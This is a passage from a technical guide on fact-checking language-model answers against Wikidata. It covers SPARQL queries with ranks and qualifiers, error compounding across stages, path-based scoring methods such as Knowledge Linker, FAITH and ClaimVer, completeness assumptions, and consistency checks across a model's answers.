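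A property that exists in the knowledge base can still be too broad or too narrow for the claim. Ma and colleagues attributed to such mismatches 11 of the 63 errors on their Wikidata triples and 25 of the 128 errors on triples from Freebase, an older knowledge base. In a related case, their agent rejected a triple about the football player Dat Nguyen because its team name referred to the 1930s and Nguyen was born in 1975. The test counted the triple as true, perhaps because it meant only that Nguyen had played for that university. Reading a property's definition and a few existing statements that use it would probably prevent many of these errors.

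The table shows the result for the Curie sentence. The third claim has no query because no property covers what a person keeps by the bed.

| Atomic claim | Item | Property | Claimed value | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Q7186 | place of birth (P19) | Warsaw (Q270) | None |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 | Q7186 | award received (P166) | Nobel Prize in Physics (Q38104) | point in time (P585): 1911 |
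| Marie Curie kept radium by her bed | Q7186 | None | None | None |

### The query for the prize

The birthplace needs only the short query from the audit record. The prize needs its year as well:

```sparql
SELECT ?s ?rank ?date WHERE {
  wd:Q7186 p:P166 ?s .
  ?s ps:P166 wd:Q38104 ;
     wikibase:rank ?rank .
  OPTIONAL { ?s pq:P585 ?date }
}
```

The second line finds every "award received" statement on Curie's item and calls each one `?s`. The third keeps only statements whose value is the physics prize, and the fourth gets the rank. The last condition gets the date from the qualifier. The prefix `p:` leads from the item to a statement, `ps:` from the statement to its value, and `pq:` from the statement to a qualifier.

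Without `OPTIONAL` in the query above, a prize with no recorded date would disappear from the results, and the checker might treat the prize as missing from Wikidata. The query retrieves the date instead of searching for a physics prize in 1911 because that search would return nothing whether Wikidata had a different year, no year or no prize. The query should return a date in 1903. The checker should compare only the year with the claim, since Wikidata's query results show a date known only to the year as January 1.

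A query for the direct property, `wdt:P166`, would omit the years and could also merge separate events. The WDQS Tutorial gives the example of the film *All About Eve*, where a query for the direct property counts two Best Actress nominations as one. A query for `wdt:P166` would likewise list John Bardeen's physics prize once, although he won it in both 1956 and 1972.

### Writing the whole query or expanding outward

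Some claims require much more than one property. Walter and Bast give the example of who was governor of Ohio at the end of 2011. To answer this, the query writer has to know that Wikidata records offices under "position held" (P39), that "governor of Ohio" has its own item, and that the start and end of a term are qualifiers. The query also has to allow for a missing end date, because the governor might still be in office. In Walter and Bast's experience, a language model without search tools can produce the right syntax and common properties, but its identifier for the office is almost always made up. Its queries vary from one attempt to the next, and for this question none was completely correct.

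Search tools help models write better queries. Walter and Bast tested the open-weight model Qwen2.5 72B on QALD-10, a set of questions about Wikidata, and scored the results of its queries by F1. The model scored 43.8 when it could only run queries and 61.7 when it could also search for items and properties. GPT-4.1 with the search tools scored 72.5 on QALD-10 but only 40.8 on queries that Wikidata users had asked others to help them write. Both models are old, and current ones probably do better. Queries can still fail because Wikidata can record the same kind of information in several ways. A model may choose one that is valid in general but that editors didn't use for the item in question, and then find nothing.

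A checker can also start from the linked items and explore their relations to other items. The agent in *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, 2026) finds the names in a claim and matches them to Wikidata items using Wikidata's search. Two fixed query templates then retrieve the relations leading to and from each item. A language model ranks the relations by relevance to the claim and keeps the best few. The agent repeats this from the newly found items, and searches the web if the facts it has gathered are not enough.

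Expanding outward helps fact-checking because the checker can retrieve data without first predicting how Wikidata records a fact. For the Curie sentence, the first expansion could return "award received" even if the checker had never mapped "won" to a property. But this method takes many more steps. With *k* relations kept in each of *N* rounds, checking one claim can take up to *k* × *N* database queries and *N* + *k* × *N* + 1 calls to a language model. Gong and colleagues set both *k* and *N* to 4, which allows up to 16 queries and 21 model calls, compared with one query for a direct lookup.

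The extra rounds help mainly with complicated claims. In tests with Wikidata alone, accuracy on FEVER, a set of mostly simple claims, leveled off after a few rounds, while claims that combined facts from several Wikipedia articles needed at least four rounds. The agent can stop too early. In 64.8 percent of its errors on FEVER, it reached a wrong verdict from the first set of facts without looking for more.

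The retrieved facts may also lack their qualifiers. Gong and colleagues define a knowledge graph as a set of triples, and the triple for Curie's physics prize contains no year. The method therefore needs another step that fetches the full statement once the search has found the right relation.

Most atomic claims don't need either method in full. Once the checker knows the item and property, it can insert them into a fixed query like the one for Curie's prize, so no model has to write SPARQL. Expanding outward is worth the extra work when no property clearly matches the claim's wording. A complete custom query makes sense for claims that involve counting or comparing, such as "Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize", because the answer may not be in any single statement on her item.

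### How errors compound

A mistake in any conversion usually spoils the query. Suppose a checker extracts 95 percent of claims correctly, links 92 percent correctly and maps 90 percent to the right property and query. These figures are invented. If the errors are independent, the share of claims that come through intact is

0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79

Out of 1,000 claims, about 950 remain correct after extraction, 874 after linking and 787 at the end. Although each step is at least 90 percent accurate, more than a fifth of the claims reach the database in the wrong form or not at all. An answer with ten claims would have all ten converted correctly only about 9 percent of the time.

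In practice, errors at different steps are seldom independent. A long sentence about an obscure person may be hard to split, link and map, so the same claims may fail at several steps. The share of claims that survive every step could range from 77 percent, if no claim failed more than once, to 90 percent, if the failures overlapped completely. With these figures, assuming independence gives a result close to the worst case.

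Whether the 92 percent applies to each name or to each claim can matter more. If it applies to each name, a claim with two names, such as the one about Curie's prize, has only about an 85 percent chance of having both linked correctly, and the overall figure for such claims drops to about 72 percent.

Kolli and colleagues report that small mistakes in linking or in choosing a relation can lead their system to a wrong verdict. Liu and colleagues found that splitting claims can do more harm than good when the claims are short and the evidence is already at hand. With the model Qwen3.5-122B, checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 87.6, against 83.5 after TriQua split it. With a larger model the gap almost disappeared, at 86.2 against 85.9. Extraction errors contributed, but the main problems in the 50 errors the researchers examined were faulty test labels and excessive strictness, since one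 rejected part was enough to reject the whole claim. A database check must still convert the answer into a query, because a sentence can't be used to query Wikidata directly, but it can skip the splitting when the answer is already a single short claim.

### Testing each stage separately

A test of the whole checker shows how often it fails but not which stage caused the failures. To test one stage, a team has to give it correct, hand-prepared input and compare its output with a correct answer. If the team instead tests the linker on the extractor's output, names that the extractor got wrong are counted as the linker's errors.

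To test extraction, people write out the claims in a sample of answers. The team then counts the claims that the checker missed, invented, or recorded without their date, condition or negation. An automatic score based on shared words, like the one *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* uses, is not enough because it barely penalizes a wrong date. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" shares nine of its ten words with the same sentence ending in 1911. The team should therefore count errors in dates and numbers separately.

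In the linking test, the linker takes the handwritten claims and returns an identifier for each name. The test should include many shared names, such as "Elvis Presley", because any linker will score well on a sample made up mostly of unambiguous names like "Marie Curie". It should also include people who have no Wikidata item, to check whether the linker returns nothing or another person's identifier.

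To test mapping and querying, the team supplies both the correct claim and the correct items. It runs the checker's query on a snapshot and compares the results with those of an expert's query. It compares results rather than query text because two different queries can be equally correct. However, a bad query sometimes returns the right value by luck. For example, a query that ignores dates will pass every test on people who won a prize only once, unless the test also requires the year. Bardeen, who won the physics prize twice, would be a good test case.

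If a stage gets 90 percent of 400 randomly chosen claims right, the margin of error is about three percentage points. To decide which stage to improve first, the team can run the whole checker once per stage, replacing that stage's output with the handwritten version. If correct links raise the share of good queries from 79 to 86 percent while correct extraction raises it only to 83, the team should work on the linker first.

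## Deciding whether the knowledge base supports, contradicts or is silent on a claim

The queries for the Curie sentence should return Warsaw as her birthplace and 1903 as the year of her physics prize. The checker then turns these results into verdicts. The birthplace claim is supported because the claimed and stored values are the same item. The claim about the radium by her bed stays undecided, whether or not it is true, because Wikidata has no property for it.

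The claim that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 is harder to check. A checker that compares bare triples finds (Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics) and marks the claim as supported. To detect the error, it must also read the year qualifier, which is 1903; her 1911 prize was in chemistry. The different year doesn't prove the claim false, because Curie could in principle have won the physics prize twice, as John Bardeen did. The checker also has to look up who won the physics prize in 1911. Wilhelm Wien won it alone, so the claim is contradicted if Wikidata's list of physics laureates is complete. Anyone can compare that list with the one on the Nobel Prize website, but most awards have no such list.

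### Rules for comparing values

When a property has several values, the checker must first choose which to use. For a claim about the present, it should use the highest-ranked statements and ignore deprecated ones. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sort statements (within property group) at least by rank*, an editor describes marking the new mayor of Washington, D.C., as preferred and returning her predecessor to normal rank. The knowledge base then contradicts a claim that the predecessor "is" the mayor, because a city has one mayor at a time. The normal-rank statement still supports a claim that he "was" the mayor, but a query for the direct property (`wdt:`) would miss that statement because it returns only the highest-ranked values.

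The checker should judge a present-tense claim by the date of the model's answer, not the date of the check. It also helps to record when a contradicted claim used to be true, because naming a former mayor is a different error from inventing one.

A deprecated statement never supports a claim. It doesn't always refute one, because a contributor to Wikimedia Phabricator notes that deprecated values are only "usually" false, so the checker should look for a better value that conflicts with the claim. The checker also can't assume that editors have set the ranks properly. Another Phabricator contributor complained that new users often add values without the right rank, or delete wrong values instead of deprecating them. If two mayors have normal rank, the checker needs the start and end dates to tell who is in office.

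Claims and stored values can also differ in detail, precision or number. The table shows how to treat the common cases. The stored values in the second, fifth and sixth rows are invented.

| Claim | Stored value | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Poland | Warsaw | Supported | Warsaw is in Poland |
| Curie was born in Warsaw | Poland | Undecided | The stored value is too broad |
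| Curie was born in Kraków | Warsaw | Contradicted | Neither city contains the other |
| Curie was born in 1867 | November 7, 1867 | Supported | The date falls in that year |
| Curie was born on November 7, 1867 | 1867 | Undecided | The stored date is too vague |
| France has 64.5 million people | 64,530,000 | Supported | The stored figure rounds to 64.5 million |
| Malia is Barack Obama's child | Malia; Sasha | Supported | One match is enough |
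| Barack Obama has only one child | Malia; Sasha | Contradicted | Two children are on record |

A person born in Warsaw in 1867 can correctly be described as born in Poland or in the Russian Empire, which ruled the city at the time. A checker that follows only Warsaw's present-day country would reject the second description. To avoid this, the checker should accept any place that contained the city at the time of birth or contains it now.

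For numbers, the checker can round the stored figure to the precision of the claim, so "64.5 million" matches any stored figure from 64.45 to 64.55 million. A figure outside that range contradicts the claim only if both refer to the same date and use the same definition. Claims with words such as "about" need a wider margin, which the team should set in advance so that nobody can adjust it to suit a particular answer.

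The rules are reversed for negative claims. One stored counterexample refutes "Southwest Airlines has never operated any Boeing 737 models", but finding no counterexample doesn't confirm the claim.

### When a different value counts as a contradiction

If the knowledge base lists a person's birthplace as Warsaw, it contradicts the claim that they were born in Paris, because a person has only one birthplace. A stored physics prize doesn't contradict the claim that someone won a chemistry prize, because a person can win many awards. The checker therefore needs information about which properties are single-valued.

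Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues (2013), in *AMIE*, a program that finds logical rules in knowledge bases, measure how close a property comes to having one value per subject:

fun(r) = (subjects with at least one value for r) / (subject-value pairs for r)

If 1,000 people have 1,020 stored birthplaces between them, the ratio of people to values is 0.98, and the 20 extra values are probably disputes or errors. If 1,000 scientists have 4,000 stored awards, the ratio is 0.25. Gaps in the data can make this measure misleading. A sample knowledge base in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) lists Curie as a citizen of Poland but omits Russia and France. If editors often recorded only one citizenship per person, citizenship would look single-valued, and the checker would reject the true claim that Curie was a French citizen.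 A person should therefore approve the list of single-valued properties. Some properties, such as "spouse" in most countries, allow one value at a time but several over a lifetime, so the checker also has to compare dates.

Ignoring this distinction leads to false alarms. In *KEA Explain*, Haskins and Adams (2025) treat two triples as contradictory when two of their three parts are similar and the third differs. This works for their example, in which one triple gives Paris as France's capital and the other gives Rome. But the same rule would treat a triple about Curie's chemistry prize as contradicting one about her physics prize, although she won both.

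KEA Explain applies the rule only after a separate step has flagged the text. That step builds one graph from the text and another from related Wikidata facts, then scores their similarity from 0 to 1. In a test on Wikipedia-style biographies, it flagged text that scored below 0.3. It often flagged accurate text, and Haskins and Adams suspect this was because it failed to retrieve obscure entities from Wikidata. If so, it treated missing data as evidence of an error. The contradiction rule can then make the problem worse by supplying a plausible explanation for a false alarm.

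### The partial completeness assumption

Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues also proposed a shortcut for properties with many values. Their partial completeness assumption is that a knowledge base with at least one value for a subject and property has all of them. For a knowledge base K, subject s and property p:

if (s, p, o) is in K for some o, then every true (s, p, o′) is in K

Under this assumption, a checker can reject a claim that a person won an award if the award is missing from that person's list and the list has at least one entry. If the list is empty, the claim stays undecided.

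For a single-valued property, the assumption holds whenever the stored value is right. For other properties, the assumption's inventors consider it reasonable when the data comes from one source, as in DBpedia, because such a knowledge base usually has either all of an entity's values for a property or none. That argument is weaker for Wikidata, whose editors and bots add values from many sources at different times. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how to build knowledge bases, concludes that the assumption is often valid but mentions exceptions, such as people with only some of their children listed.

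The partial completeness assumption fails for Curie's awards in the sample knowledge base from Razniewski and colleagues' survey. The knowledge base lists her physics prize and the Franklin Medal but not her chemistry prize, so a checker using the assumption would mark the true claim that she won the chemistry prize as contradicted. Razniewski and colleagues suppose that she received 37 awards in all, so the list would contain only about 5 percent of them.

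Much smaller gaps can also cause many wrong verdicts, because most of a good model's claims are true. Suppose a checker tests 1,000 claims about awards, of which 900 are true, and every person has at least one stored award. If the knowledge base has 90 percent of the true awards, it will have no match for 90 of the true claims or for any of the 100 false ones. The checker will mark all 190 as contradicted, and only 53 percent of those verdicts will be right. With 99 percent of the true awards, the figure rises to 92 percent.

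A checker can look for evidence that a list is complete instead of assuming it. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) tested clues such as whether the person is well known, whether the list has stopped changing and whether it has the expected number of entries, such as two parents. Combining the clues worked well for nine of the ten properties tested. The exception was "spouse", where it remained hard to tell whether someone had married more often than the data showed. A list is also probably complete if it has exactly as many entries as a reliable published total, such as the number of physics laureates.

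For a property that can have many values, such as awards received, the checker should return "contradicted" only when there is a specific reason to think the knowledge base lists all of them, and it should save that reason in the audit record. Otherwise the claim should stay undecided, perhaps with a note that the knowledge base lists other awards for the person but not the one claimed.

### Scoring claims that have no direct match

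Related facts can make an unmatched claim more or less plausible. In 2015, Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues, in *Computational Fact Checking from Knowledge Networks*, introduced a way to score them, now known as Knowledge Linker. It treats the knowledge base as a network and looks for paths from the claim's subject to its object. The score of a path P is

W(P) = 1 / (1 + Σ log k(v))

The sum covers every entity v between the two ends of a path, and k(v) is the number of links v has. The claim receives the score of its best path. Well-connected entities lower the score because a link through them is weak evidence. For example, two people who are both linked to "United States" may have nothing else in common.

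Take the false claim that Curie was born in Paris, with invented link counts and natural logarithms:

| Path from Marie Curie to Paris | Links of the entities in between | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Through Pierre Curie, her husband, who was born there | 50 | 1 / (1 + 3.91) = 0.20 |
| Through the Curie Institute and the city's 5th arrondissement | 20 and 100 | 1 / (1 + 7.60) = 0.12 |
| Through France | 500,000 | 1 / (1 + 13.12) = 0.07 |

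Adding the logarithms of the link counts ranks paths in the same order as multiplying the counts, so the best path has the smallest product. The products here are 50, 2,000 and 500,000. The path through the institute therefore ranks above the one through France, even though it is longer.

The claim's score is 0.20, but the paths show only that Curie had ties to Paris, not that she was born there. A direct link would be even more misleading. If the graph records Paris as one of Curie's residences, there are no entities in between, so the sum is zero and the false birthplace gets the maximum score of 1. Ciampaglia and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't account for the type of relation and can't handle negation. A checker should therefore never use this score to override a stored birthplace.

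The scores are also hard to convert into verdicts. Ciampaglia and colleagues removed the direct links for the true claims and tested whether those claims still outscored false ones, such as "Rome is the capital of India". The true claims scored higher at least 95 percent of the time in all four subject areas. This includes US state capitals, where the researchers later corrected their published figure from 61 to 100 percent. But outscoring an absurd alternative does not prove that a claim is true, and chatbots' errors are usually more plausible than this example. On statements about people's degrees and institutions, the scores correlated only weakly with human ratings, at 0.17 and 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement.

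*Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking* (Shiralkar, Flammini and colleagues, 2017) takes the type of relation into account. Its method, the Relational Knowledge Linker, calculates the similarity, u, between each relation on the path and the relation in the claim. It counts how often relations in the data meet at the same entity, as "spouse" and "child" do, and gives less weight to relations that occur alongside almost everything. Two relations are similar if they tend to occur alongside the same others. The formula divides each entity's penalty by u, so a less similar relation makes the penalty larger.

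In this version, a direct link scores u instead of 1. If "residence" and "place of birth" have a similarity of 0.6, Paris scores 0.6 as Curie's birthplace and Warsaw scores 1. That is an improvement, but 0.6 is still high for a false claim. The two relations are similar because people tend to have both, not because one implies the other. The method would also miss the error in the year of Curie's prize. Shiralkar and colleagues removed dates and numbers from their graph and left time-dependent facts for future work.

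All path methods fail when the necessary links are missing. Qudus, Pokharel and colleagues (2026), in *No Need to Be a Know-It-All*, give the example of Anne Frank's parents, Edith and Otto, whose marriage and children are missing from an excerpt of Wikidata. They used language models and other software to extract such facts from text and add them to the graph. This improved all ten path methods they tested. In the best case, the probability that a true claim outscores a false one rose by 24 percentage points. However, the audit trail is weaker, because some of the evidence now comes from software that may have misread the text.

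### FAITH and the problem of opposite relations

FAITH, the medical checker from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, builds on both formulas. It matches the medical terms in a claim to UMLS concepts and finds the shortest path between them. If it can't match a term, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. For a path through entities e₁ to eₖ and relations r₁ to rₖ₋₁, the score is

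W = S / ( Σ e^(α·PR(eᵢ)) / u(rᵢ₋₁, r) + 1 / u(rₖ₋₁, r) )

where the sum runs from i = 2 to k − 1, and:

- r is the relation in the claim.
- S is the average similarity between r and the relations on the path. FAITH turns each relation's name into a vector and measures the angle between vectors, which gives a value from −1 to 1.
- PR(eᵢ) is an entity's PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the graph. The constant α is 100. Central entities lower the score, much as well-connected ones do in Knowledge Linker.
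- u is the similarity that Shiralkar and colleagues calculate from the data.
- The last term accounts for the final relation without penalizing the claim's object for being central.

The score for a whole answer is the average of its claims' scores. Zhou and colleagues interpret positive scores as agreement with medical knowledge and negative ones as contradiction.

The penalty for central entities is probably tiny in most cases. PageRank values normally add up to 1, so the average across UMLS's 3.4 million concepts is about 0.0000003, and e^(α·PR) is almost exactly 1. The term reaches 2.7 only for a concept with a PageRank of 0.01. So the score for most paths depends on the number of steps and the two similarity measures.

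Zhou and colleagues added S because the type of relation can reverse a claim's meaning. Their example is "indication", a reason to give a drug, and "contraindication", a reason not to. But S probably cannot separate the two. The denominator is positive, so the score is negative only when S is. The vectors for "indication" and "contraindication" are unlikely to point in opposite directions, because the words look alike and appear in the same kinds of text.

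Suppose a model recommends a drug for a disease, and UMLS links the two directly by "contraindication". The score for a direct link is S × u, so if S is 0.7 and u is 0.8, the dangerous claim gets 0.56, which counts as agreement. A true claim with a two-step path, an S of 0.5, u values of 0.5 and 0.6 and no central entities gets only 0.5 / (2 + 1.67), or 0.14, so no cutoff could accept it and reject the dangerous claim.

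Averaging makes this worse on longer paths. Even if "contraindication" had a similarity of −0.8, a second relation with a similarity of 0.9 would raise the average to 0.05, making the score positive again.

These figures are invented, and FAITH's scores tracked clinicians' ratings better than rival methods' scores did. But a method can do well on average and still fail on opposite relations, where mistakes could harm patients. As a simple safeguard, the checker could check each claim against a list of opposed relations before calculating any score. It should send such conflicts to a clinician, because both relations can be true for different patients. For example, beta blockers treat stable heart failure but can be dangerous when the condition suddenly worsens.

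A low positive score is ambiguous too, since it can mean that the claim is false or just that UMLS has little on the subject. It is a reason to look for more evidence, which is one of the uses Zhou and colleagues tested, but the verdict should remain undecided.

### Language models as the final judge

In *ClaimVer*, Dammu, Naidu and colleagues (2024) leave the verdict to a language model. Their system links the names in a text to Wikidata items and searches for paths of up to three links between them. It then gives the text and the triples it found to a model that they trained for the task. The model splits the text into claims and labels each one "attributable" (supported), "contradictory" (contradicted) or "extrapolatory" (undecided). It also cites the relevant triples and writes a short explanation.

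ClaimVer also gives each text an attribution score from 0 to 1. Every claim gets a label value c, which is 2 for attributable, −1 for contradictory, and 1 or 0 for extrapolatory, depending on whether the model cites any relevant triples. It also gets a match score m. Half of m is the similarity in meaning between the claim and the triples, and half is the share of the claim's entities that appear in them. The formula is

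score = 1 / (1 + e^(−γx)), with x = Σ m·c

where γ is 3 if x is negative and 1 otherwise, so that false texts lose more than true ones gain. The claim that Southwest Airlines never operated a Boeing 737 has an m of 0.933 and a c of −1, which gives a score of 0.057.

The published examples with several claims don't fit this formula. One text about Crater Lake has an attributable claim with an m of 0.942 and an extrapolatory claim with no triples. The sum gives a score of 0.87, but Dammu and colleagues report 0.719, which is the score you get if you first divide x by the number of claims. Their other examples also fit the average much better than the sum.

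Averaging can also rank a partly contradicted text above an unverified one. If a text has one supported and one contradicted claim, each with an m of 0.8, then x is 0.4 and the score is 0.60. A text whose claims are all undecided, with no relevant triples, scores 0.50. A reader therefore needs the separate verdicts.

The verdicts can be wrong as well. One of ClaimVer's published examples is the claim that Airbus is based in Blagnac, a suburb of Toulouse. The model labels the claim attributable and cites three triples. One places a subsidiary, Airbus Operations, in France, another gives Toulouse as the headquarters of Airbus Corporate Jets, and the third places Blagnac in France. None of them shows that Airbus is based in Blagnac or that Blagnac is a suburb of Toulouse, yet the model's explanation states that they confirm the second point. The model may have drawn these facts from its training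 and credited them to Wikidata.

An entailment model is a more specialized judge that takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A checker could turn a stored statement into the sentence "Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" and pair it with the claim. GraphEval judges triples from a model's answer this way, but against a supplied text rather than a knowledge base. Entailment models are good at matching different wordings, such as "received" and "was awarded". But a sentence about one prize doesn't show whether Curie won others, so the model may treat a claim about her chemistry prize as a contradiction.

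A general language model used as a judge can follow written rules about such cases, but it may make the same factual errors as the model under test. It makes sense to use fixed rules wherever the claim and the statement have the same property, and to keep the judge for cases where wording is the only obstacle to comparing them. The judge's prompt should include the statement's rank, its qualifiers and any evidence that the list is complete, because the judge can't apply the rules without them.

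### What a reviewer can inspect

The methods differ in how much of a verdict another person can retrace.

| Method | What a reviewer can inspect | What is hard to inspect or missing | Can it identify a contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The statement, its rank and qualifiers, and the rule | Whether a list of values is complete | Yes |
| Knowledge Linker | The path and all link counts | The type of relation, which the formula ignores | No |
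| Relational Knowledge Linker | The path, link counts and similarities | Each similarity depends on the whole graph | No |
| FAITH | The path and every term of the score | Why two relation names have similar vectors | Only if the average similarity is negative |
| KEA Explain | Both graphs and the triples that differ | Why the system treats two labels as similar | Yes, but it may confuse gaps with errors |
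| ClaimVer | The cited triples, label and explanation | Why the model chose the label | Yes |
| Entailment model | The two texts and the probability of each verdict | Why the model chose those probabilities | Yes |

A transparent method isn't necessarily accurate. Anyone can reproduce Knowledge Linker's score for the claim that Curie was born in Paris with simple arithmetic, but the score doesn't indicate where she was born. ClaimVer's model is much harder to inspect, but the triples it cites are enough to reveal the Airbus mistake.

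A written explanation is less useful than the cited evidence, because a model can produce a convincing reason for a wrong label. Dammu and colleagues use software to confirm that the cited triples are among those retrieved and that the quoted claim appears in the text. This catches invented evidence but not irrelevant evidence, as the Airbus example shows. A reviewer can catch irrelevant evidence by reading a sample of the "supported" verdicts with the explanations hidden and deciding from the cited triples alone whether each claim follows.

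## Checking whether a model's answers agree with one another

A lookup cannot decide a claim when the knowledge base has nothing on it, but the checker can still compare the claim with the model's other answers. If two answers cannot both be true, at least one is wrong, and the checker can detect this even when the knowledge base covers neither.

### Rewording, logic and rules about the world

In a rewording test, an evaluator asks a model the same question in several ways. If the model answers "Warsaw" when asked where Marie Curie was born and "Paris" when asked for her birthplace, at least one answer is wrong.

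A logic test compares answers connected by words such as "not", "and" and "or". A model that accepts "Curie was born in Warsaw" should reject "Curie was not born in Warsaw", and one that accepts "Curie won prizes in physics and chemistry" should accept each half. For models that attach probabilities to statements, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) gives the simplest rule, which is that the probabilities of a fact and its negation should add up to one. A model that gives the Warsaw claim 0.9 and its negation 0.4 breaks this rule.

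A world-rule test needs outside knowledge. Logic alone doesn't prevent "She was born in 1921" and "She died in 1909" from both being true, so the checker needs a rule that nobody dies before they are born. It also needs a rule for inferring that if Marie Curie was Irène Joliot-Curie's mother, then Irène was one of Marie's children.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) uses rules about time, space and kinship to score how inconsistent a model's answers are. For time, the model answers questions about which of two events came first, and each answer becomes an arrow between them. If the model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, the arrows form a circle, which is a contradiction. The score is the share of arrows that must be removed to eliminate every circle, here one in three. It doesn't identify the wrong answer, since removing any of the three arrows breaks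 the circle.

### Linked questions from stored facts

Software can use the facts in a knowledge base to generate questions whose answers should agree. From the triple (Irène Joliot-Curie, mother, Marie Curie), it can produce "Who was Irène Joliot-Curie's mother?" and "Name all of Marie Curie's children." It can then follow the links to each person's dates and ask about those. Each question should go into a new conversation, because a model can repeat its earlier answer if that answer is in the same conversation.

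Follow-up questions matter because ordinary text seldom has enough overlapping claims to test. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied software that looks for conflicts among facts retrieved from a knowledge graph. For each fact, it checks whether another chain of facts connects the same two entities and implies a different relation. With handwritten kinship rules, it caught at least 99.8 percent of one type of planted contradiction and raised false alarms in at most 0.8 percent of cases. But those contradictions were designed to include a second chain. In the small sets of facts retrieved for questions written by people, only 2.5 percent of facts about named entities had one.

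The software also failed on errors that nobody had planted. Jwa and colleagues had language models identify such errors by comparing facts with Wikidata. The software flagged these errors about as often as it flagged supported facts, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The facts came from a graph rather than a chatbot, but the claims in a chatbot's short answer probably overlap just as little.

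### Running Wikidata's constraints on a model's claims

Wikidata also supplies rules called property constraints. In *Formalizing and validating Wikidata's property constraints using SHACL and SPARQL*, Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues (2024) counted 32 types of constraint and estimated that 99 percent of properties have at least one. They wrote SPARQL queries to look for violations of every type. Once a checker has converted a model's claims into Wikidata's format, it can load them into a temporary database and run these queries there.

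The table applies five of the types to invented and real examples.

| Constraint type | What it requires | Violation in a model's claims | Could the claims still be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference within range | Death comes from −1 to 150 years after birth | Born in 1921, died in 1909 | No |
| Single value | One value, such as one place of birth | Born in Leeds and born in York | No |
| Contemporary | Two linked entities existed at the same time | Born in 1921 to a mother who died in 1919 | No, but a father can die months before the birth |
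| Inverse | Two items link to each other through paired properties | Irène's mother is Marie, but Marie's children include only Ève | Yes, if the list was not meant to be complete |
| Item requires statement | An item with one property also has another | A FIFA player number without an occupation | Yes, the model only left something out |

The last two types mainly find missing statements. That helps editors fill gaps in Wikidata, but a chatbot's answer always leaves out most facts about its subject, so these constraints would flag nearly every answer. To use the inverse rule, the checker should ask the model for a complete list of Marie's children. If the model then omits Irène, its answers conflict.

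The range constraint's lower limit of −1 allows a death several months before birth, presumably because many Wikidata dates are imprecise. If both claims give exact dates, the checker should apply the stricter rule that nobody dies before birth.

### A violation is a warning

Wikidata saves values that break a constraint but shows the editor a warning, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. In *Constraint-a-thon*, Peel (2022) quoted a Wikidata help page to editors: "Constraints are hints, not firm restrictions". Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single value* likewise describes a single-value property as one that "generally" has one value. Editors can mark a constraint as mandatory or as a suggestion, and can list exceptions. For example, the Canary Islands are a listed exception to the rule that a place has one capital, because they have two.

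Some constraints have far more exceptions. A 2020 report quoted on Wikimedia Phabricator found 15 constraints with more than 100 exceptions each, including one with 2,095. A true statement can also break a constraint because of how an editor entered it. Ferranti and colleagues give the example of the statement that Stralsund was the capital of Swedish Pomerania until 1815. Wikidata reports a violation because the editor entered the end date with "temporal range end", and the constraint allows only the more general "end time". The help pages that define the constraints are also ambiguous in places, so two programs can apply the same constraint differently.

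A checker should not treat every violation as an error by the model. Isaac Newton's father died about three months before his son's birth, so a strict version of the "contemporary" constraint would reject two true claims. A person should choose a short list of rules that have no exceptions, such as that a mother is alive when her child is born. Two claims that together break one of these rules cannot both be true. Other violations should prompt a closer look, especially since Wikidata's own statements sometimes break its constraints.

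Even when two claims break a hard rule, the conflict doesn't show which one is false. Both claims stay undecided unless a lookup settles them. The audit record should store the two claims with the rule they break.

### Four answers about one potter

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Helena Marsh, an invented potter who has no Wikidata item. Each question goes into a new conversation:

| Question | Answer |
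|---|---|
| When was Helena Marsh born? | 1921 |
| When did her mother die? | 1919 |
| How old was she when she opened her pottery? | 24 |
| When did the pottery open? | 1945 |

A lookup returns "undecided" for all four answers. But Marsh's mother could not have died two years before giving birth to her, so the first two answers cannot both be true.

The other answers suggest which one is wrong. Someone who was 24 at some point in 1945 was born in 1920 or 1921, which fits the stated birth year. The checker can resolve the conflict by dropping only the mother's date of death. If it drops the birth year instead, it must also reject the age or the opening date, because together they still imply that Marsh was born after 1919.

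This makes 1919 the most likely error, but the evidence is weak. All the answers came from the same model, which may have produced 1945 by adding 24 to a birth year it had made up. If it had given 1950 as the year of the mother's death, all four answers would have been consistent but could still all have been false.

### Logical consistency in fact-checking

The main study of logic tests over knowledge graphs is *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The researchers built three sets of true-or-false questions from Freebase, Wikidata and NELL, a knowledge base that software compiled from web pages. They gave the models relevant facts from the graph with each question, so the models' mistakes were not simply due to missing knowledge.

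If M(p) is the model's verdict on a claim p, a consistent model satisfies three rules:

- M(not p) = not M(p)
- M(p and q) = M(p) and M(q)
- M(p or q) = M(p) or M(q)

Average consistency was 0.74, where 1 means the model never broke a rule. After further training on questions of this kind, it rose to 0.88. The models were mostly small and are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of how consistent today's best chatbots are. The finding that training can raise consistency is more likely to apply to them.

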